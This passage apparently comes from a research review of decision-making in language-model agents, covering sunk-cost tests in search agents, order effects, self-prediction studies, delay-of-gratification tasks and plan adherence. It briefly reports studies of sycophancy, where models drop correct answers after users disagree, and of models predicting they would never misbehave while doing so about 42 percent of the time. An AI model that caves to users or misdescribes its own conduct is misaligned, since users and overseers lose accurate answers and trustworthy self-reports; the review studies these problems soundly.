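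Other vignette results are mixed. Bose cites tests of eight models that found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects. *CogBias* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even though expected value favoured stopping. A useful vignette would make the two options nearly equal, so that even a small sunk-cost effect could change the answer.

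### Search agents with a dead end behind them

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, examined the question by giving agents a task instead of stories. The agents answered questions about fictional people and events by searching a small collection of short documents. One question asked which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. A chain of four documents led through a delegation to the curator and then to the answer. Another chain led through the organizing committee to a different person and organization, and had no connection to the answer.

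In two of the three conditions, Xiao and Yu filled the agent's transcript with ten searches and their results before it began. In one, the searches followed the wrong chain. In the other, the neutral condition, they covered unrelated documents from the same collection, and the history was almost the same length. The third condition had no history. The agent had twelve tool calls of its own in every condition, so the earlier searches did not reduce the number it could make. Xiao and Yu counted a switch of strategy if at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the right chain.

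If p₀, p_N and p_D are the switching rates with no history, a neutral history and a dead-end history, then

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

The first bracket measures context load, which is how much any ten-step history reduces switching. The second measures the effect of dead-end content. With no history, every model switched every time. The table gives the rates for the other two conditions.

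| Model | Neutral history | Dead-end history | Effect of dead-end content |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
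| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 |

Context load mattered only for Qwen3-Next, where it accounts for 13 of the 76.5 points. The equation holds whatever the numbers are, so its interpretation depends on how well the neutral history matches the dead-end history. The two match well in length and format, but only the dead-end history contains a plausible lead. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, was not tested because its safety filter blocked the fabricated histories.

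The agents had no indication that the lead was false. Each past search had returned a list of document titles with no sign of failure, and the user told the agent to continue from where it had left off. An agent that obeyed would keep following the committee. Some of the drop in switching may therefore come from misleading evidence or obedience, neither of which would violate history-independence.

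If the agents were persisting because of the effort already spent, they should have persisted more as the number of past steps grew. Xiao and Yu also tried histories of two and five steps. Qwen3-Next already switched much less often after two steps, which suits a response to having a lead better than a response to accumulated effort. The other models showed smaller drops in switching or none.

Staw's explanation for people was personal responsibility, so ownership of the work ought to matter too. In a separate comparison, the researchers put a summary of the dead-end steps before the question and described it as either the agent's own work or notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in any model. The largest estimate, again for Qwen3-Next, was 8 points in the unexpected direction, with less switching after someone else's work. This counts against the idea that the agents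 were justifying their own earlier choices. However, agents may have been less inclined to continue with the dead end after a summary than after a full transcript, and if nearly all of them switched, ownership could have made little difference.

In an exploratory version, the agents did the unproductive work themselves. The search tool steered their first five searches towards the dead end and then worked normally, and all the calls shared a budget of twelve. Many agents answered before reaching a normal search. Only 12.5 percent of Qwen3-Next's runs reached one, compared with 99.5 percent of Opus 5's. Of those runs, 96 percent of Qwen3-Next's and 85.4 percent of Opus 5's then switched. Agents that keep searching may differ from those that stop, so these switching rates don't show what the agents that stopped would have done if they had continued. The results do suggest that an agent can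 fail to switch because it thinks it has finished. The main experiment counts such an agent as persistent because it never makes a search that could qualify as a switch.

### The order of the evidence

Xiao and Yu also varied the order of search results. The first page always showed one document supporting a wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one neutral document. Only the order of the two non-neutral documents changed. Agents had three tool calls, which they could use to search or open documents.

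Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models choose the wrong answer more often, by 7.6 points for GLM-5 and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. Fable 5 left too many answers blank for a reliable estimate. When the researchers put all the evidence in the prompt in full, without search, they detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next (7.5 points).

The order of documents can affect an agent's answer by changing which ones it reads. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, Opus 5 gave that answer in none of the 58 runs where it opened the document supporting the right answer, and in 43 percent of the 142 runs where it did not. The agents in these two groups had different evidence, so their different answers do not violate history-independence. Unread evidence is a weaker explanation for MiniMax M2.5's errors, because it opened the document supporting the right answer in 181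 of 200 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of those.

Even this order effect may be a tie-break. Each collection had three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one. An agent that searched once and opened one document of each kind had evenly balanced evidence, while an agent with every document in its prompt could see the three-to-two majority. An agent with no reason to favour either answer may choose by order without going against any preference, so the difference in evidence could explain why the order effect almost vanished when agents had all the documents. Many agents declined to choose, and GLM-5 did so in 89 percent of runs. Real search engines are designed to put the best results first, so rank is also useful evidence when an agent uses one.

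To test for a true order effect, the experimenter would have every agent open the same documents, with evidence that favours one side, and vary only the order. This would correspond to the gambling test in which an agent has the same wins and losses in a different order.

### Half-filled nets

In the vignettes and the search tasks, the experimenter decides what has already happened. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, also reran a game in which players build up the investment themselves. In each of 300 rounds, the player sees how many crabs, octopuses and fish are on offer and picks one kind to add to a net. A full net scores a point. The net holds only one kind of animal, so switching to another empties it. The numbers on offer usually change gradually but sometimes jump.

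The animals already in the net reduce the work that remains, so they are not a sunk cost. Suppose a net has room for 33 animals and already contains 20 crabs, with crabs coming at 2 per round and fish at 6. Finishing with crabs takes seven rounds and starting again with fish takes six, so the player should switch and lose the 20 crabs. With 25 crabs in the net, finishing takes only four rounds, so the player should keep catching crabs.

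Molinaro and colleagues calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. This number, the indifference point, is 0 for an ideal player and positive for one that persists too long.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
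| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to one animal throughout 30 of its 40 games and switched once in each of the other ten, so it has no finite indifference point. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, switched too readily.

Most of these models persisted longer than they should have, even though they could see every offer. They may have overvalued the effort spent filling the net. They may also have miscalculated, which is plausible for GPT-5 because Molinaro and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. In either case, play depends on the net's present contents and the offers, so persisting too long does not by itself violate history-independence. A violation would require a player to treat two nets of 20 crabs differently because one took four rounds to fill and the other took ten, with the same offers and the same number of rounds left.

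Another result from the same paper suggests that some models simply repeat themselves. In its main task, players chose a potion to brew and guessed its recipe. The recipe never changed, so a failed guess could never succeed later, and players lost no stored progress by trying a new one. GPT-5.4, playing through a web page, chose the same potion as in the previous round 84 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people, and tended to repeat its guesses even after they had failed.

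### Why stories and tasks disagree

The vignettes and the agent tasks require different skills. Bose named both options in the vignettes and said which was better, so the model only had to pick it. Xiao and Yu's agents had to recognize that a line of search was unpromising and come up with another. An agent can be poor at that even if it gives no weight to past effort.

Recognition may explain some of the success on vignettes. Staw's experiment is famous and textbooks warn against the sunk-cost fallacy, so a model may have learned the approved answer, as it may have with textbook lotteries. In Bose's tests, the same model never went along with a wrong majority when the prompt described a conformity experiment as an ordinary task, but did so in 83.3 percent of cases when the prompt named the experiment. Naming the sunk-cost experiment had no such effect, and neither did replacing the standard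 story with invented projects. Recall of a particular story therefore seems unlikely to explain Bose's sunk-cost result, though a model could also apply the general lesson to a new story. Stopping was so clearly the better choice that the model would hardly have needed either recall or the lesson.

Imitation of the transcript is a better candidate explanation for behavior in the agent tasks, where past actions appear in the same format as the model's next action. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this in six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). Each model saw a record of a failed tool call followed by its error message. The probability of repeating the failed call, among four candidate actions, rose from 0.06 before the record to 0.54 after it. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83 percent of the effect remained, so most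 of it came from having the call's wording in the transcript. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76 percent of the effect.

A model that copies a failed call is influenced by the past, but it isn't necessarily giving weight to the resources already spent on that call. Erasing the past doesn't solve the problem either. When Gumaan deleted the failed attempt altogether, agents made exactly the same mistake 2.6 times as often, because they were back in the context that had produced it and no longer had the failure as evidence.

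Within each family Gumaan tested, the larger model copied less, so these results may not generalize to frontier models. But larger models sometimes get stuck too. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found that in 13 of them the model repeated invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. By contrast, *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents on long research tasks frequently abandon their current direction. Most of Xiao and Yu's models also left the dead end more than 90 percent of the time.

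An agent may instead read its history as evidence that a line of work is promising. This would explain Qwen3-Next's large drop after only two steps and the lack of an ownership effect, but so would copying. Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments is ambiguous in the same way. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked GPT-5.6 Luna to check it, the share of the model's searches that contained the suggested name rose from 14 to 79 percent, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. The model may have copied the name, or searched for it as a reasonable way to check the guess and then missed the evidence against it.

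Three changes to the dead-end history would help to separate these explanations.

| Change to the history | If the agent honours sunk costs | If it copies the transcript | If it reads the history as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the stated price of each past search, with the same money left | Persists more | No change | Little change |
| Describe the same searches and results in different words | No change | Persists less | No change |
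| State that the route is a dead end | Still persists | Still persists | Switches |

The first change matters most for history-independence because it changes the past expense but not the remaining options. The expense could still have a small effect as evidence, since an agent may assume that someone who paid 50 dollars per search had a good reason to expect results. The experimenter can rule out this inference by telling the agent that the price was chosen at random.

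## Language models predicting their own later choices

Some planners lack foresight by design because they replan at every step or look only a few steps ahead. A language model has no fixed planning depth, but an experimenter can test its foresight by asking what it will do and comparing the answer with its later choice.

### Asking a model about itself

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared such answers with measured behaviour on nine evaluations. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is an academic subject, and they measured how often the model gave up a correct answer after the user disagreed. The model also predicted this rate for each subject. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured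 rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relation.

| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking about the model itself did not. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. The 0.35 may partly reflect averaging, which removes some of the noise in the answers. Another comparison avoids this problem by scoring each model's answers against every model's behaviour. A model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of the other models.

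Blandfort and Pawar checked several other explanations for the weak correlations. They dropped cases where the measured behaviour was too noisy to predict. The models gave stable answers to repeated questions, so random answering is not the explanation. The researchers also rewrote their descriptions in the third person, so that only the final question showed whether it was about the model or about AI agents in general. The two questions then gave about equally accurate predictions. When a model saw its own measured record on other conditions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that model's behaviour better (0.28) from the same record.

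On behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In an evaluation of misuse under pressure, every model predicted that it would never misbehave, but the measured rate of misbehaviour averaged about 42 percent among the models whose behaviour varied enough to score.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not describe themselves detectably better than the smaller models did, though the data can't rule out a modest improvement. The four evaluations with long interactions were harder than the others because the model saw only the opening situation and had to predict how a user or a set of tools would respond, as well as what it would do itself.

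### One answer or a general tendency

Earlier research was more encouraging. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers and concluded that the models had privileged access to themselves. Researchers usually test for this access by training two models on the same record of one model's behaviour. If that model predicts itself better than the other model does, it must be using something that the record does not contain.

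Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a similar advantage without special training. They used four tasks and allowed no written reasoning, so that a model could not produce the answer and read it back. In one task, the model predicted a particular word of its own response. In another, it predicted which side it would take in an ethical dilemma. In the third, it worked out which question had produced a given response, and in the fourth, it wrote clues from which a fresh copy of itself could guess a secret word. On average, models did better with their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021).

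The ethical dilemmas come closest to the foresight premise. The researchers estimated each model's considered choice by letting it reason through a dilemma ten times. They also asked for an immediate prediction of that choice and, separately, for an immediate answer to the dilemma. GPT 5.2's predictions were closer to its considered choices than its immediate answers were, so it could partly anticipate how reasoning would change its answer.

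A language model may predict its later choice by considering the dilemma more broadly than it does when answering immediately. Naphade and colleagues found that asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction spread its attention over more of the text. Copying this attention pattern into the run with the immediate answer reproduced about 24 percent of the shift from the immediate answer to the prediction. Whether this counts as introspection is debatable, but the foresight premise only requires the prediction to be correct.

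Blandfort and Pawar offer a way to reconcile these results with their own. They repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting a property of its next response, such as the second word, rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent. The trained model hardly improved at describing its behaviour across situations, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that the internal activity that leads to a response already contains information about it, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. On this account, a rate over many situations is harder to learn because it isn't present in any single calculation. They have not yet tested this hypothesis on the models' internal activity.

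The studies also use different controls. Naphade and colleagues did not ask models about AI agents in general, so their result doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from general knowledge. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) notes a reply to Binder and colleagues that attributes the self-prediction advantage to similarity between models. Lindsey also added a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. This is evidence that the model has some access to its present internal states, but it provides little evidence about later choices.

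Newer results are still mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models on claims about their own and each other's behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers were more helpful to outside models predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger models.

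Training a model on its own record can also change the behaviour that the record describes. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict how often they would agree with various kinds of statement, and all four improved. But after training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its earlier behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). Gemma's behaviour changed much less, and its predictions fitted its earlier and new behaviour about equally well. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama also described its earlier behaviour, but in their table its predictions fit the new behaviour better (0.93 against 0.74).

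### How much foresight the money pump needs

A sophisticated chooser has to predict one choice at one node, and it can usually see the whole decision tree. This is closer to predicting a single answer than to describing a general tendency, so the more favourable results are the relevant ones for a short problem. In a long task, the agent can't yet see the text it will be reading when it makes the later choice, so it has to rely more on knowledge of its tendencies.

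The forecast doesn't have to be very precise. Suppose the agent in the example tree applies CVaR at 0.85 and expects to gamble at the node with probability q. For q up to 0.75, declining the trader's lock is worth

352.9 − 176.5q

by its objective at the start. Paying 100 for the lock is worth 252.9. The agent should therefore buy the lock if q is above about 0.57. If it will almost certainly gamble, a forecast of 0.7 leads to the same decision as a forecast of 0.99.

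Forecast errors matter more when the true probability is near 0.57. Forecasts by Blandfort and Pawar's models differed from the models' measured rates by 23 points on average, even when the models saw the exact questions. The flattering bias could also matter if a model regards abandoning its plan as a fault. A model that would gamble 65 percent of the time might then forecast 50 percent and decline a lock that it needs.

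A model could satisfy the foresight premise with a good general theory of AI behaviour and no special self-knowledge. It could reason that AI agents like it usually take the option with the higher mean, predict that it will gamble, and buy the lock. The prediction would be right even though the CVaR agent gambles for a different reason.

General knowledge about AI agents fails to predict an agent's own later choices when that agent is unusual. With CVaR at 0.78 instead of 0.85, the agent prefers the sure 3000 both at the node (3000 against 2974.4) and at the start (115.4 against 0), so its preference doesn't reverse. But if it assumes it will choose like most AI agents, it expects to gamble, values declining the lock at 0, and pays 100 for protection it doesn't need. Engineers who have trained a model to have an unusual attitude to risk should be especially concerned about this error.

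How much models differ from one another depends on the task. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 4 percent of the reliable variation in accuracy across academic subjects is specific to a model, because models find the same subjects hard. In tests where an airline's agent must refuse forbidden requests, nearly all the variation is specific to a model. In those tests, the correlation was 0.11 when models predicted themselves and −0.09 when they predicted AI agents in general. Both correlations rest on only seven conditions per model, but they give no sign that either method works where a model differs from its peers.

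### Waiting for a larger reward

An agent can also show poor foresight by starting a plan and then giving it up. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, a language-model agent could stop and receive 1 or keep waiting, and it received 2 if it waited to the end. The researchers ran the task 84,540 times on eight older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B.

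The agent stopped at the first opportunity in 6.2 percent of runs. Bogdanov and colleagues report that it stopped at some point in 17.6 percent, but their count of 14,025 early stops is 16.6 percent of the runs. The higher figure may be an average over experimental conditions. By either figure, the agent began to wait and later gave up in more than a tenth of the runs, although the payoffs had not changed.

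Impatience does not explain these later stops. At every step, an agent that discounts later rewards chooses between 1 now and 2 at the end, and the end gets closer with each step. If waiting was worthwhile at the start, it is even more worthwhile later. This holds even for hyperbolic discounting, because the smaller reward is immediately available at every step.

Many agents stopped because of the roles the researchers gave them, such as a child, a senior or someone who craves sweets. An agent playing a child who craves sweets may be following its instructions when it eats the marshmallow. The odds of stopping at any given step were 8.65 times as high for a child as for an adult, and 5.6 times as high for a senior. Without these roles, nearly every agent waited to the end. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung,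 2026) found the same in 19,200 runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone, where 24.1 percent of agents stopped early.

The roles don't account for the change in the agents' reasons over time. In the first steps, 43 percent of the agents that stopped mentioned a craving. In the last steps, 16 percent did, while 42 percent weighed costs and benefits and 20 percent mentioned fatigue or boredom. The agent's next choice can't change how long it has already waited, so treating past waiting as a reason to stop looks like a breach of history-independence and would be a sunk-cost effect in reverse. But Bogdanov and colleagues warn that the agents' explanations may not reflect what produced the choice, and suggest that the models were reproducing the way people talk about self-control.

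Random slips could explain many of the later stops. If an agent that waits at first has a 0.7 percent chance of stopping at each later step, it has about a 12 percent chance of giving up before the end. But the risk varied by step. For some models it was concentrated in the first few steps, and for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small it rose again near the end.

The task also does not distinguish naive from sophisticated choosers. An agent that gives up later still gets 1, so without discounting it loses nothing by trying, and even an agent that correctly predicts it will give up should start by waiting. Deducting 0.03 for each step of waiting would change this, because waiting to the end would yield 1.4 and giving up after ten steps would yield 0.7. An agent that expects to give up after ten steps should then stop immediately and take 1, while a naive one would start waiting and end up with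 less. The experimenter should also ask the agent at the start to forecast its later choice, which Bogdanov and colleagues did not do.

### Looking ahead with a simulator

To predict its own later choice, an agent usually has to predict the situation it will face. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) studied this part of the problem in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. By foresight they mean predicting how the environment will change, not what the agent will do. They gave nine models a simulator for trying out actions before taking them. In the four agent tasks, which included crossing a frozen lake and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment.

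Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21 percent of the agent tasks, and its success rate rose from 47 to 48 percent. Llama 4 Maverick used it almost every time, and its rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. Forcing the models to simulate before acting reduced their average performance further.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents judged poorly when to simulate, misread the results, or kept replanning without making progress. Part of the loss may have occurred simply because each simulation used one of a limited number of turns, leaving agents that simulated often with fewer turns to act. Agents that called the simulator more often did worse, but they may have called it more on difficult tasks.

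Researchers have since proposed remedies. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) has the agent decide when to simulate. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) also gives the agent the simulator's estimate of the current state. Other players make simulation harder. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) used language models to simulate the board game Diplomacy, and the agents' plans succeeded more often in the simulation than in the real game. When agents compared more candidate moves, the predicted gain grew but the actual gain did not. The search tended to pick moves whose value the simulator had overestimated, unless the other players' moves were known in advance.

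An agent's forecast of its own success combines uncertainty about the environment with uncertainty about its own choices. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents were overconfident, and that they were less well calibrated after seeing a proposed solution than before starting. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Claude models became more overconfident as they progressed through software tasks, while most OpenAI models became modestly better at telling success from failure.

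Training can improve such forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to state its confidence at each step. Before training, its confidence hardly distinguished steps in successful episodes from steps in failed ones. After training, when a step from a successful episode was paired with one from a failed episode, the model gave the successful one the higher rating 68 to 85 percent of the time. Its confidence at the first step already separated the tasks it would fail from those it would complete, but was less reliable at separating good and bad attempts at the same task. An agent deciding whether to pay for a lock needs something like this second ability, because it has to predict how it will act within a task it has already been given.

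### When a forecast shapes the choice

Models are much better at carrying out a plan they have just written. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), language models stated a plan before bidding in auctions. When the plan named an amount, the correlation between that amount and the bid was 0.97 to 0.99, and the two differed by less than a dollar on average. The models lost money mainly because they chose poor plans. An experimenter who asked one of these models for its next bid would usually get a correct forecast.

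Longer plans are harder to keep. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of coding agents with various plans or none. Periodically repeating the plan reduced violations and improved results, so some violations probably happened because the plan had lost its influence on the agent. Summarising the context can remove the plan altogether. Departing from a plan may also be sensible once the agent has learned more, so *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) counts only the steps that are still necessary.

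A model's written plan may correctly predict its later choice because the plan causes that choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) offers some evidence of this. When the researchers replaced an agent's reasoning in a text-based grid world with reasoning from a different decision, its action followed the replacement. A model that writes "I will take the 3000" in the example tree may take it because those words are still in its input, even if it would have gambled without them. It would act like a resolute chooser, who also predicts their own choices correctly.

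Asking a model for a forecast can change the choice being forecast. To measure foresight, the experimenter should collect forecasts in some sessions and choices at the node in others, using the same description of the tree. If the two agree, the model can foresee its choice without help from its own earlier statement. In a third group of sessions, the model should make a forecast and then choose with that forecast still in the text. If forecasts are accurate only in this group, the forecast is influencing the choice.

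The experimenter should also ask the model what a capable AI agent would do at the node. If that answer predicts the model's choice as well as its forecast about itself does, the model may be relying on general knowledge, though the foresight premise still holds. To test whether it can do more than that, the experimenter can train it to have an unusual attitude to risk, leave that attitude out of the prompt, and check whether its forecasts change along with its choices.
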